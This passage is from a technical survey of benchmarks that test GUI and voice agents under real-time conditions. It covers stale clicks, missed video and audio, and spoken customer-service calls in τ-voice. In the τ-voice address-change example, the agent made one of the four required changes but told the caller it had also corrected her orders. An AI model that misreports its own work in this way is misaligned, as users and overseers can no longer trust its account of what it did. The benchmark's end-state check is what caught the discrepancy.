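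The tasks are deliberately easy, and an agent entered a timing study only after passing a version in which the screen waits for the agent to act. The studies also include controls for ordinary mistakes. In one, the authenticator code changes after 14 seconds, long after the agent typically responds, so an agent that fails has probably misread or mistyped the code.

Chen and Wang run the tasks under three conditions:

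- In Paused, the task stands still while the agent thinks and acts.
- In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in Live, at the same times, but the harness accepts any action that was right for the first screenshot.
- In Live, nothing waits, and the action must be right when the application receives it.

Comparing Paused with Replay shows whether a changing screen confuses the agent, since the original answer stays valid in both. Comparing Replay with Live shows how much success the agent loses because the task changes while it works. With only Paused and Live, a tester couldn't tell these two effects apart.

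### From 100% to 0%

Each experiment has 100 trials. In the simplest experiment, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that runs on the tester's own machine, needed 5.3 seconds to click a notification that lasted 4 seconds. The model succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and failed in every Live trial.

In the balloon task, the agent dropped from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live, even though it met the deadline. The balloon moved at 8 pixels per second, so it travelled 40 pixels during a 5-second response, and the agent clicked about that far behind it. The trading task also dropped from 100% to 0%, because the signal reversed after two seconds, while the model was still deciding.

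The same arithmetic explains why the results are so extreme. At 2 pixels per second, the balloon moves about 10 pixels during the response, and the original click hit it in all 100 trials. At 4 pixels per second, it moves about 20 pixels, and the click missed every time. So the edge of the balloon is probably between 10 and 20 pixels from where the agent aimed. Because the model's response time hardly varies, a small increase in speed takes the score from perfect to zero. These percentages make the cause of the failures clear, but they don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

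An agent that uses one model to plan and another to locate the click fell partway, from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live.

To confirm that old coordinates were the problem, Chen and Wang kept the model call, the moment of commitment and the arrival time the same, and changed only which screenshot supplied the click position. With the balloon moving at 4 to 16 pixels per second, using the latest screenshot before commitment instead of the first one raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

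### Refreshing a click or thinking again

An agent that notices a change could also throw away its answer and run the model again. The table shows how many of 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B succeeded under each approach.

| Situation | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Refresh only the position or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
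| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Named balloon moves among others at 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Running the model again adds up to 6.1 seconds, during which the balloon keeps moving. At 2 pixels per second, this turns 100 successes into 100 failures. It works well when the screen changes once and then stays still. (The 100 at 1 pixel per second may not involve a second run at all. A restart requires the balloon to move 6 pixels, which takes 6 seconds at that speed, and the model has probably answered by then.)

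Refreshing the click position takes about a millisecond, but only because Chen and Wang wrote a separate update rule for each kind of task. The code that finds a balloon doesn't help on an unfamiliar website. The rules also can't correct a buy order after the signal has changed to sell, because that requires a new decision. With a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, refreshing the click position raised success at 8 pixels per second from 0% to only 69%.

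Su and colleagues built a more general watcher, NightWatch. A very small model continuously checks the screen for a fixed set of conditions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target of the next click is still there. Depending on the results, the harness interrupts the main model, cancels its pending action, or takes the next screenshot early because the page is ready.

On 100 OSWorld tasks, NightWatch cut the share of steps with a stale action from 17.4% to 8.3%. Su and colleagues call an action stale if the screen changes and makes it invalid before the agent carries it out. Success barely changed, at 68.0% compared with 66.3%, which is within the variation between runs. Most stale actions on OSWorld therefore probably do no lasting harm, because the screen is usually still and the agent can try again. NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the main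 model can answer, because the model has to start again after an interruption.

### How far the results reach

Chen and Wang also propose their own agent harness, Chronotope, which includes the update rules. They compare it with Agent S3, an existing harness, using Qwen3.8-27B in both. When the agent had 16 seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded in 100% of trials and Agent S3 in 88%. With 8 seconds, Chronotope stayed at 100% and Agent S3 fell to 0%. With 1 second, neither succeeded.

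Chronotope's median response time was 85.5% shorter. Most of the reduction came from having the model write less text, and much of the rest came from locating the target without separate model calls. Moving the harness's own work onto the graphics processor, which Chen and Wang present as a main feature of the design, shortened the total time by only 2.4%.

The same people designed the five tasks and wrote the update rules that do so well on them, so the comparison with Agent S3 is weak evidence about other tasks. The timing experiments ran local models on one graphics processor. A leading commercial model could be faster or slower, depending partly on how busy the company's servers were. The main finding doesn't depend on Chronotope, however, because it comes from the original agent, which was right in every Replay trial with the balloon and wrong in every Live trial.

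### A prompt that lasts 650 milliseconds

Some interfaces change faster than a target that moves for several seconds. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a prompt that appears after a short delay and asks for F12, Enter or Esc. The prompt stays on screen for 250 to 2,000 milliseconds, depending on the test, and the key press has to reach the server before it disappears. The paper's ordinary agent, which runs a fast local model, typically needed 567 milliseconds to respond.

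Much of that time goes into generating the answer, so Dong and colleagues tried doing this work before the event. In their method, Adaptive Anticipatory Policy Trees (AAPT), the model uses the time while the screen is quiet to write a short list of prompts that could appear and the key to press for each. When a prompt appears, the model only has to name the matching entry, and a program presses the key.

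With a window of 650 milliseconds, AAPT succeeded in 33 of 42 trials and the ordinary agent in 21. Neither pressed a wrong key. An agent that predicted two steps ahead but replanned after every screenshot scored zero, because it still had to write out its answer after the prompt appeared.

AAPT needs about 2.4 seconds of quiet beforehand to prepare its list. With one second or less, it failed every trial. The list must also be the right length. In a version with five possible keys, a limit of five entries produced no wrong key presses, but a limit of seven produced 15 in 42 trials, because the model filled the spare places with vague entries like "Unknown prompt". AAPT works only if the possible events can be listed in advance. On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, a test with timed events on web pages, AAPT solved six and the ordinary agent solved seven.

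Short windows are also hard to test with. In the five-key version, Dong and colleagues set the window at 900 milliseconds so that the ordinary agent would meet it about half the time. During the main trials, the same server responded about 100 milliseconds faster, and the agent passed all 42. Although the model and task hadn't changed, the test could no longer measure any benefit from preparing in advance. They therefore recommend publishing the agent's response times and running the ordinary agent alone to check that the window is still challenging.

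A failure that looks like slowness can also have another cause. In one condition with a long wait, the ordinary agent scored 0 out of 42. The logs showed that after about eight checks of an unchanged screen, the model had started writing its actions in a format the harness rejected.

Dong and colleagues collected 19 documented time limits to see how realistic such tests are. By default, Windows allows 500 milliseconds between the two clicks of a double-click. A short Android pop-up message lasts 2 seconds, the start-up menu on many Linux computers 5 seconds, and a login approval request in the Duo app 60 seconds. Outside games and start-up keys, an agent usually has at least a few seconds, but it may not get the whole period. For example, an authenticator code typically lasts 30 seconds, but an agent that first reads it two seconds before it expires is in the same position as an agent in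 Chen and Wang's task.

### How other benchmarks treat time

Chen and Wang compare ChronotopeGym with 21 other tests. Seven, including Mind2Web, use saved data, so nothing can change while the model computes. Another nine, including OSWorld, WebArena and Online-Mind2Web, run working software. Their environments can change while the model computes, but the agent gets no new screenshot until it has acted, and a slow action normally counts as much as a fast one. AgentStudio is a partial exception because it has an optional time limit.

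The remaining five build time into their tasks. The oldest, MiniWoB++, is a set of small browser tasks from 2018. By default, it multiplies the reward for success by the share of time remaining. Most later papers dropped this time scaling and scored each task as passed or failed. That makes results from computers of different speeds easier to compare, but an agent that finishes just before the limit gets the same score as one that finishes at once.

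DynamicGUIBench, the subject of Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, concentrates on what happens between screenshots. It has 149 tasks, built on OSWorld, with four kinds of change:

- A warning or error interrupts the work.
- The task depends on something that was visible only briefly, such as a recent selection.
- A list changes, so the agent has to choose the newest or cheapest item and can't rely on its position.
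- Something in a text, picture or video tells the agent when or how to act.

In one task, a message on a login page says there is a cache error and tells the user to click Refresh. The message disappears before the next screenshot, so an ordinary agent misses the change, in Chen and Wang's terms, and keeps clicking Login without success.

The best existing agent that Liu and colleagues tested completed 15.1% of the tasks. Their own agent, DynamicUI, which picks out the important frames from a recording of the screen, completed 22.1%. Simply adding three evenly spaced frames helped little, giving 16.4%. DynamicUI also depends on advice from a second model, GPT-5.4-mini. When the small model that operates the computer had to advise itself, the score fell to 11.3%, below the ordinary agent's, so the improvement doesn't come from the recording alone. The baselines are mostly small or older models,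 so the scores are weak evidence of how the best agents of late 2026 would perform.

DynamicGUIBench doesn't measure when an action arrives, so it can't distinguish a missed message from a late click. AAPT's test and DynaCU-Bench penalise late actions. LivingScreen uses videos that keep playing, but it doesn't penalise late actions. According to Chen and Wang, only ChronotopeGym distinguishes the causes of a timing failure. Their list omits OSWorld 2.0 and SentinelBench, where a slow agent can also fail, though neither records all four events.

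### Whether to stop the clock

The main argument for pausing is that it isolates the quality of the agent's decisions. If an agent fails even when the environment is paused, a faster model with the same judgement would fail too. In the Lite version of *VideoGameBench* (2025), three games pause while the agent thinks, yet the best overall score was only 1.6%, so speed was clearly not the main problem for those models. Pausing also makes repeated tests fairer, because a busy server can't change the result. With pausing, the 100-millisecond shift that spoiled Dong and colleagues' trials would have had no effect.

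The argument against pausing the clock is that the resulting score can greatly overstate how ready an agent is for live use. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on 120 browser games, both with the clock paused and in real time. VISTA, an agent harness running GPT-6.1 Sol, won 56.1% of paused games and 38.3% of real-time games. On another collection of games, it fell from 84.1% to 42.9%.

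The loss depended heavily on what happens when the player does nothing. In games where an idle player soon loses, VISTA dropped from 56.7% to 16.7%. It lost about seven points on average in the other two groups: games that keep moving but don't punish a pause, and games that wait for each move. Even in games that wait, thinking time came out of the agent's 2,000 seconds of playing time. The paused score may therefore be a reasonable estimate for an agent that edits files on a desktop where little else changes, but it would be a poor one for an agent that has to react to an alarm.

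A paused score is also no guide to which agents will lose the most in real time. Zhao and colleagues' own harness, AutoPILOT, lets the model write short programs that watch the screen and keep playing between model calls. It won 73.1% of the time when paused and 68.6% in real time, a drop of 4.5 points, compared with 17.8 for VISTA. In real time, VISTA did no better than a plain harness without VISTA's visual memory.

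Even with the clock paused, scores reflect more than judgement. AutoPILOT was 17 points ahead of the other harness, although both used the same model. Each agent could call the model at most 100 times, but AutoPILOT could carry out a whole series of moves with one call.

Testers learn more by running the same tasks both in real time and with time paused while the agent thinks, because the difference between the scores shows how much the agent loses by being slow. But pausing or simulating time requires control over everything that keeps time. A harness can freeze a game that runs inside its own browser, and a test of spoken conversation can use simulated time. A harness can't freeze Microsoft's servers while an agent edits a spreadsheet on OneDrive, so tests on live services always run in real time.

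## LivingScreen and DynaCU-Bench: video and sound on the screen

The screenshots an agent gets after each action contain no sound and miss anything shown briefly in between. An agent can therefore fail a task with video or sound because it never received the information, even if it had enough time to act. This differs from ChronotopeGym, where an agent can fail because its click arrives too late.

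If an agent gets a frame every 5 seconds and a video shows a caption for 2 seconds at a random moment, the chance that a frame captures the caption is 2/5, or 40%. In general, the chance of catching something that lasts *d* seconds with a frame every *T* seconds is *d*/*T*, or 100% if *d* is at least *T*. If a task depends on three 2-second captions at unrelated moments, the agent in this example has a 6.4% chance of seeing all three.

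A better model wouldn't improve these chances. An agent that always answers correctly when it sees the caption would pass about four runs in ten. It would look unreliable, although only the timing of the harness's frames varied.

### LivingScreen: the agent decides what to watch

In *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a browser-based replica of a short-video app. The videos start automatically and keep playing while the model generates its next action. The agent sees only what is on the screen and has no access to the page's structure or the video files.

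The benchmark, LivingScreen, has 499 tasks and 1,528 videos, mostly real clips from Chinese datasets. There are three kinds of task:

- Basic actions, such as liking a video or jumping to a certain point in it.
- Multiple-choice questions about several videos and their comments.
- Longer jobs, such as checking a feed for videos that break a rule and reporting them.

After most actions, the agent gets a single screenshot. To see more, it uses `watch`, which records the screen for up to 60 seconds at 0.1 to 30 frames per second (1 by default). `wait` lets time pass and returns one screenshot at the end. `watch` covers only the period the agent asks for, so the agent can miss a caption that appears while it thinks between recordings. But it can pause the video or click on the progress bar to go back.

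A program grades the actions by checking that the likes, reports and other records on the server exactly match the expected ones. For the questions, it checks the chosen option.

People succeeded on 94.0% of the tasks and watched 9.7% of the videos' total running time. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded on 69.3% and watched 11.9%. People only glanced at 52% of the videos, while each of the four best models did so with at most 26%. In 39% to 61% of the runs that an annotator reviewed, these models watched too little of a video that mattered. Telling one of them to glance at each video first, as people do, lowered its success rate from 65.6% to 59.4%.

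The share of running time doesn't fully measure how much video the model processes, because it ignores the frame rate. Ten seconds of video counts the same at 30 frames per second as at 1, although the model receives 30 times as many frames at the higher rate.

### DynaCU-Bench: recording between actions

*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) separates observing from acting, so the agent doesn't have to ask for a recording. Its benchmark, DynaCU-Bench, has 100 browser tasks in ten groups, including podcasts, meetings, phone calls, rotating product displays and messages that disappear. A run ends after 15 steps or at a time limit, which is the length of the media plus a fixed margin and any time the observation software needs. A program checks the final page in 93 tasks, and the other seven rely partly or entirely on a model judge.

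The observation software, AOI, works with existing models:

1. Between actions, it samples the screen about three times a second. It keeps a frame only if at least 1% of the pixels have changed, and passes on at most five frames per step.
2. It records the computer's sound. If the recording isn't silent, the speech recognition model Whisper transcribes it.
3. With each action, the agent's model also writes a short description of what is new on the screen. The descriptions and transcripts stay in the agent's history after the images are gone.

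In one task, the agent has to enter a project's new launch date, which a speaker announces in a meeting. The ordinary agent couldn't hear the speaker and waited for all 15 steps. With AOI, the agent read the date in the transcript and finished in two steps.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. In the middle column, the agent got AOI's text format, which includes a list of the elements on the page, but no extra frames or sound.

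| Model | Screenshots only | AOI's text format only | Full AOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 57% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 48% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 46% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 29% | 45% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18% | 34% | 55% |
| Fara-7B | 17% | 21% | 34% |

About half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 48-point gain and 19 of Claude's 44 points came from the text format, which has nothing to do with video or sound. Claude's 82% is also slightly high, since two more runs gave 78% and 76%.

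Claude scored between 56% and 58% with all five ways of choosing the extra frames. Gemini 3 Flash scored 57% without the extra frames and 45% with them.

Claude's results on the podcast tasks are harder to explain. It passed one of ten without sound, one with transcripts, and nine when it had transcripts and also wrote descriptions of the screen, although a podcast gives it little to describe. Writing things down may have helped it use the transcripts, but the two setups with transcripts could also have differed in some other way.

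On the browser games, Claude's score fell from five out of ten to two with AOI. Li and Shi attribute this to the time AOI takes at each step, which makes the agent react too late.

### Choosing how to record

Several settings in a harness for video and sound can decide whether an agent passes. The table shows what the two papers fix or report.

| Setting | LivingScreen | DynaCU-Bench with AOI |
|---|---|---|
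| Frame rate | The agent chooses, from 0.1 to 30 per second | About 3 per second, at most 5 frames per step |
| Length of recording | The agent chooses, up to 60 seconds | The time since the last step, with a 70-second sound buffer |
| Source of sound | Not reported | A virtual audio device |
| Alignment of sound and frames | Not reported | Grouped by step |
| Playback position at the first observation | Not reported | Not reported |

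**Frame rate.** The harness needs a frame at least every 2 seconds to be sure of catching a 2-second caption. AOI samples often enough, but its other limits can still exclude the caption. On a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen, 1% is about 20,700 pixels, so AOI could ignore a small caption that changes fewer pixels than that. The five-frame limit matters most for slow models. Grok-4 took 80 to 180 seconds per call, enough time for 240 to 540 samples, but received at most five frames.

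The sound buffer has to be longer than the longest gap between two observations. With a 70-second buffer and a gap of 80 to 180 seconds, AOI could lose between 10 and 110 seconds of speech. Li and Shi attribute Grok-4's low score of 25% to running out of time, but lost speech may also have contributed. A typical 3.5-second recording holds only eight or nine words and usually cuts off a sentence, so AOI also includes the previous 3.5 seconds.

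OSWorld's dummy audio device discards the sound, while DynaCU-Bench uses a virtual device that another program can record from. If several runs share a machine, each needs its own device, or one agent may hear audio from another's run. The harness can play a short tone before the run and check that it appears in the recording. Without this check, a broken audio connection would look as if the agent had ignored the sound.

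**Alignment.** If a presenter says "this one" while pointing at the second of three products, a one-second delay between sound and picture could make the agent choose the third. *OmniGUI* (Henry, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by cutting both video and sound at the end of one action and the start of the next. AOI's record gives the period each step covers, but a transcript of several seconds doesn't show which word belongs to which frame. A harness could timestamp every word and frame from the same clock, then check the alignment with a test clip that flashes and beeps at the same moment.

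**Playback position.** A video's playback position is part of the starting state, like the cursor's position in OSWorld's document task. Suppose a video shows a price from second 3 to second 5. If the harness takes its first screenshot at second 4, the agent sees the price. If the page loads faster on the next run and the screenshot comes at second 6, the agent misses it. LivingScreen fixes which videos each task uses, but that alone doesn't prevent this difference between runs. The harness should hold the video at the beginning until the agent is ready and save the playback position with every frame.

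A continuous recording also helps the tester, even if the agent never sees it. GraceBench, the phone test in *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), starts recording before the agent's first decision and matches the video to the agent's actions. A tester can then check whether a caption appeared while the agent wasn't observing the screen.

### Checking that a task needs the video or sound

An agent can sometimes solve a task that includes a video without watching it. To filter out such tasks from LivingScreen, Yao and colleagues gave a text model only the titles, hashtags and similar information, and discarded every task it could solve, about a quarter of the total.

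DynaCU-Bench seems to have needed a similar check. Claude passed seven of ten interview tasks without hearing the questions. Li and Shi made a separate set of 12 tasks with a different synthetic voice and new terminal recordings. Claude passed 11 with AOI and 11 with screenshots alone, so this set provides no evidence that AOI helps an agent hear or watch.

OmniGUI labels each of its 709 phone recordings by whether the agent needs the sound or video. Annotators first tried to choose each action from the screenshot alone, and were then given the sound and video. In recordings where at least one step needed sound or video, removing both lowered Gemini 3 Pro's step accuracy from 57.9% to 48.9%. In the other recordings, accuracy stayed at about 69%. The recordings replay a person's actions, so the agent can't change what happens next, but the same check would work for a live test.

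Sound and video can lower a model's score when the task doesn't need them. On OmniGUI tasks that need only a screenshot, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.3% with sound and video and 48.3% without them.

### Comparing models that take different inputs

LivingScreen gives models that accept video the recording itself, and gives models that accept only images the recording's frames as a series. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the image-only models, succeeded on 45.6% of the tasks, compared with 69.3% for Gemini.

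Gaps like this probably have other causes besides the type of input. GPT-5.5, another model that received images, completed only 50.9% of the basic actions, which require very little watching. To measure the effect of input type, a tester could give Gemini the same recording once as a video and once as images.

Sound raises the same problem. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, which takes audio directly, passed only two of 12 DynaCU-Bench audio tasks, while Claude passed all 12 with AOI's transcripts. gpt-realtime-2 understood the speech almost perfectly but failed to find the right field on the page. It passed 11 tasks when it also got AOI's list of page elements, so the original gap is not strong evidence for transcripts.

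These tasks don't show what an agent misses when it relies on transcripts. AOI transcribes only speech, so the agent can't hear an error beep. A task that depends on the beep would be impossible for that agent and possibly easy for one that hears audio directly.

Reporting two scores is probably fairest. In one test, every model gets the same frames, transcript and page information, which makes the models easier to compare. In the other, each model gets the best input it accepts, which is closer to what a user would experience. Some models can't take both tests. Henry and colleagues left out GPT-4o because its APIs didn't support the mix of sound and video their test uses.

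### Real-time games

Two tests from October 2026 control how much the agent misses while it computes a response, though neither includes sound. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 web and game tasks that produce one frame per second. A model that takes 5 seconds to answer receives only the newest frame and misses the four before it. It would therefore catch a 2-second caption about 40% of the time, even though the environment produces enough frames to show the caption every time.

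Tang and colleagues also use a clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens the model writes, which removes the effect of a busy server. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the environment paused, 30% with the token clock and 14% in real time, so a fast server alone would not close the gap. Quick answers aren't enough either, since Jev 1.13 responds in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Astra.

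*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 small games whose clock can be slowed down or paused. The harness normally returns a screenshot within 50 milliseconds of an action, so almost all of the delay comes from the agent. At the hardest level, GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% with the clock paused. One author, who hadn't seen the games before, passed nine of 20 at normal speed.

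When Astra could also write code, its score at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. Like AutoPILOT's programs, its scripts kept watching and acting between the model's responses. In one game, a script found moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds.

Slowing the clock works because these games are silent. A harness can show the same frames 64 times slower, but speech at that speed would be unrecognisable.

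## τ-voice: testing agents in spoken conversation

A harness can deliver speech in short pieces and stop the clock between them, instead of slowing the speech down. Ray and colleagues do this in τ-voice (March 2026), the spoken version of the customer service test τ²-bench. It uses the same tasks, tools and policies as the text version, so testers can compare an agent that speaks with one that types.

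### An address change by phone

In one retail task, a customer named Mei Patel wants to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one. She also wants to correct her address, which the shop has as 443 Maple Drive instead of 445. The agent has to make four changes: exchange the jigsaw, correct the address on two orders, and correct the address in her profile. In a text conversation, each change takes one tool call once the customer has agreed.

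On a phone call, the agent first has to identify the caller from speech. Patel doesn't remember her email address, so she spells out her name, and the agent might not find her account if it mishears one letter. The agent and the caller can also talk at the same time. In a run with Google's Gemini Live, the agent said "Hello!" three seconds into Patel's opening sentence.

A pause can also be ambiguous, since the caller may have finished or may be looking for her order number. Many voice systems use a small separate model to detect which. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the agent cuts the caller off if this model ends the caller's turn too early, and seems slow if it ends the turn too late. Some speech isn't meant for the agent. When Patel said "Give me a moment" to someone else, the agent replied, "Sure, take your time."

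The caller also notices when the agent is silent. After Patel said "Jigsaw first", the agent said nothing for five seconds, and she had to speak again.

The agent made only one of the four changes. It corrected the profile and told Patel it had also corrected her orders. The end-state check caught this because the stored orders still had the old address.

### Two hundred milliseconds at a time

The harness divides a call into 200-millisecond ticks. In each tick, the agent receives 200 milliseconds of the caller's audio, and the harness plays 200 milliseconds of the agent's. The conversation is full-duplex because both can speak during the same tick.

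The agent's server may send more speech than fits into one tick, so the harness keeps the rest in a buffer:

*a*ₜ = the first 200 ms of (*B*ₜ₋₁ + *n*ₜ)

*B*ₜ = whatever remains, or nothing after an interruption

Here *a*ₜ is the audio played in tick *t*, *B*ₜ₋₁ is the buffer left over from the previous tick, and *n*ₜ is the new audio from the server. If the server sends three seconds of speech at once, the harness plays it over 15 ticks. If an interruption comes after five ticks, the harness clears the buffer, and the caller never hears the other two seconds.

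The text of the agent's speech can arrive before the audio, so the harness releases the text in proportion to the audio already played. This keeps the caller from reacting to words the agent hasn't spoken yet.

The voice services in the study measure time by the audio they receive, so the harness can wait between ticks without creating a gap in the call. If the caller's model needs 1.5 seconds to write an answer, the call's clock pauses until the answer is ready. Ray and colleagues could therefore use GPT-4.1 as the caller without needing it to respond at conversational speed.

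Only the caller gets this extra time. If the agent takes three seconds to answer, the call contains three seconds of silence, unlike in ChronotopeGym's Paused condition. However, tool calls return instantly, so the agent never has to keep the caller waiting for a database lookup.

### How the harness builds a caller

The harness produces the caller's audio in four stages:

1. GPT-4.1 writes the next line from the task's script. Its instructions ask for short answers, fillers like "um", and names spelled letter by letter.
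2. A speech synthesiser from the company ElevenLabs reads the line. Clean calls use two American voices. Realistic calls use an elderly woman's voice and four voices with Bengali, Sichuan, French or Maharashtrian accents.
3. In realistic calls, the harness adds background noise such as a busy street, about one sudden noise per minute (a car horn or a barking dog, for example), and occasional coughs or remarks to other people.
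4. It compresses the sound to telephone quality. In realistic calls, it also muffles one utterance in five and removes about 2% of the audio in short bursts, as a bad connection would.

Another set of rules controls when the caller speaks. The caller answers after the agent has been silent for one second, and speaks again if the agent doesn't reply within five seconds. In realistic calls, while the agent is talking, a language model checks the conversation every two seconds to determine whether the caller should interrupt. A separate prompt determines whether the caller should add a backchannel, a short sound like "mm-hmm" that shows the caller is listening. If the agent interrupts, the caller stops after one second.

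These thresholds affect how hard the test is. If the caller waited half a second instead of one, for instance, it would start speaking during more of the agent's pauses.

A fixed seed makes the timing of random events, such as car horns and missing audio, repeatable. The words still vary because language models produce both sides of the conversation. If the agent phrases one answer differently, the caller's reply may come two seconds later, so the same horn covers a different letter of the customer's name.

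### From 85% in text to 26% on a bad line

τ-voice has 278 tasks: 114 in retail, 114 in telecom and 50 for an airline. In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of them. The table shows the results for three voice models from late 2025 and early 2026. The middle rows add one group of difficulties at a time to the clean retail calls.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, clean | 31% | 49% | 51% |
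| All domains, realistic | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Retail, clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Retail, noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Retail, accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Retail, turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Retail, realistic (all three) | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Most of the gap between the voice models and GPT-5 is present even in calls with clean audio, but speech may not be the main cause, because GPT-5 also reasons before it answers. GPT-4.1, which doesn't, scored 54% in text, only three points more than xAI's voice model scored in clean calls.

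On average, accents lowered scores by ten points, turn-taking (interruptions, backchannels, coughs and remarks to others) by seven, and noise by four. The accent effect comes mostly from the xAI and OpenAI systems. Accent isn't its only cause, because the instructions for the Bengali voice also specify speech that sounds far away, and those for the Maharashtrian voice specify faint room noise. Ray and colleagues treat the accent results as indicative because the voices are synthetic.

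The smaller differences could be due to chance. OpenAI's model scored 71% in one clean retail run but 67.5% over two runs combined, which implies about 64% in the other. The four points that xAI's model gained with harder turn-taking are well within that gap of about seven points.

### Four measures of turn-taking

An agent can fix the customer's order and still be unpleasant to talk to, so Ray and colleagues also measure how it handles the conversation:

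- Responsiveness is the average of two rates: how often the agent responds when the caller finishes a turn, and how often it stops talking within two seconds when the caller interrupts.
- Latency is the average delay of those two reactions.
- The interruption rate is the number of times the agent starts talking before the caller has finished, as a share of turns. It can exceed 100%, since an agent can interrupt the same turn twice.
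- Selectivity is the average share of backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people that the agent correctly ignores.

| Provider | Responsiveness | Latency | Interruption rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 69% | 1.14 s | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 0.90 s | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 83% | 1.15 s | 84% | 57% |

OpenAI's agent looks best on the first three measures, but it ignored only 2% of backchannels. An agent that stopped talking at every sound would always yield to interruptions and have a selectivity close to zero, so neither number means much without the other. The averages also combine very different results. For example, xAI's agent ignored 93% of backchannels but only 21% of remarks meant for someone else.

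### Ninety-one failed calls

A simulated caller can also make mistakes, so two people reviewed 91 failed calls to find out how often it caused the failure. They identified the first critical error in each call, agreeing on 76 and settling the rest by discussion.

Of these calls, 43 came from tasks that two text models had solved but most voice agents failed on a clean line. The agent caused the failure in 34 of them (79%). The other 48 came from tasks that most voice agents passed on a clean line but failed in realistic calls, and the agent caused the failure in 43 of them (90%). The caller caused the remaining 14 failures, and in four of those it hung up before the agent had finished.

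The agents' most common mistakes were in reasoning or execution (29 calls) and mishearing words (26 calls). Identifying the customer was the biggest obstacle, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out, and they could do nothing else until they had identified the customer.

Every task in the sample had been solved under easier conditions, which excludes impossible tasks. We therefore can't use the sample to estimate how many failures come from faulty tasks, a common problem in τ²-bench.

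### Scores from newer voice models

Ray and colleagues report that the best τ-voice score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. They attribute the last and largest jump, 29 points in about two months, to a voice model that reasons explicitly.

Some newer agents divide the work between two models. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes how GPT-Live-1 listens and speaks, and passes difficult reasoning and tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra while the conversation continues.

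In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a ranking of voice models, listed Phonic 1 at 79.9%, GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 74.5%, Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6% and Gemini 3.8 Live with extended thinking at 68.6%.

The newer version of the test, 2.0, has 50 tasks per domain, GPT-5.5 as the caller and only two voices, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. If the caller contradicts its script, the harness discards the call and runs it again, up to three times. This removes some false negatives of the kind the reviewers found, but it also means scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The November ranking seems to mix them, since it gives GPT-Realtime-2 39.8%, the same figure that *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported in May.

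Scores also depend on who runs the test. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 67% when Sierra tested it and 52.1% when Artificial Analysis did. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 from Sierra's leaderboard, about ten points above the figure from Artificial Analysis. The improvement since early 2026 is much larger than these discrepancies, but the ranking of the top four isn't reliable.

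### Recorded speech and instant tools

Real people hesitate and correct themselves in ways that a speech synthesiser may not reproduce. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 100 recordings of 12 people, most of whom spoke into built-in microphones. Its simulated tools return fixed results immediately, so a slow database can't add to the measured delay, though a busy model server still can.

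In one recording, the speaker asked about flights to Rome on 1 June, then changed the request to Milan on 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 started its search 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished, so it searched for Rome. The harness can trace the error to the early search because it logs each tool call on the same timeline as the speech.

GPT-Realtime had the highest success rate, at 60% overall and 59% on recordings where the speaker corrected themselves. A system that chained speech recognition, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser succeeded 45% of the time overall but only 18% of the time on recordings with self-corrections. Its speech recogniser could finalise the first version of a request before the speaker corrected it.

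Gemini Live 3.1 said nothing in 22 of the 100 cases, although it had called tools in most of them. In three of the 22, every call was correct, so a database check would have passed them even though the customer never got a reply.

Every agent hears the same recorded speech, which makes the comparison fair, but the recording can't answer questions. If an agent asks how to spell a name, it gets 30 seconds of room noise. Another weakness is that the model judge may accept numbers up to 5% off, so a currency exchange of $1,040 could pass when the speaker asked for $1,000.

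### Interrupting at a chosen moment

In τ-voice, a model decides when the caller interrupts, so two agents rarely face the same interruption at the same point in their work. He et al. keep τ-voice's ticks but time the caller's behaviour according to what the agent is doing.

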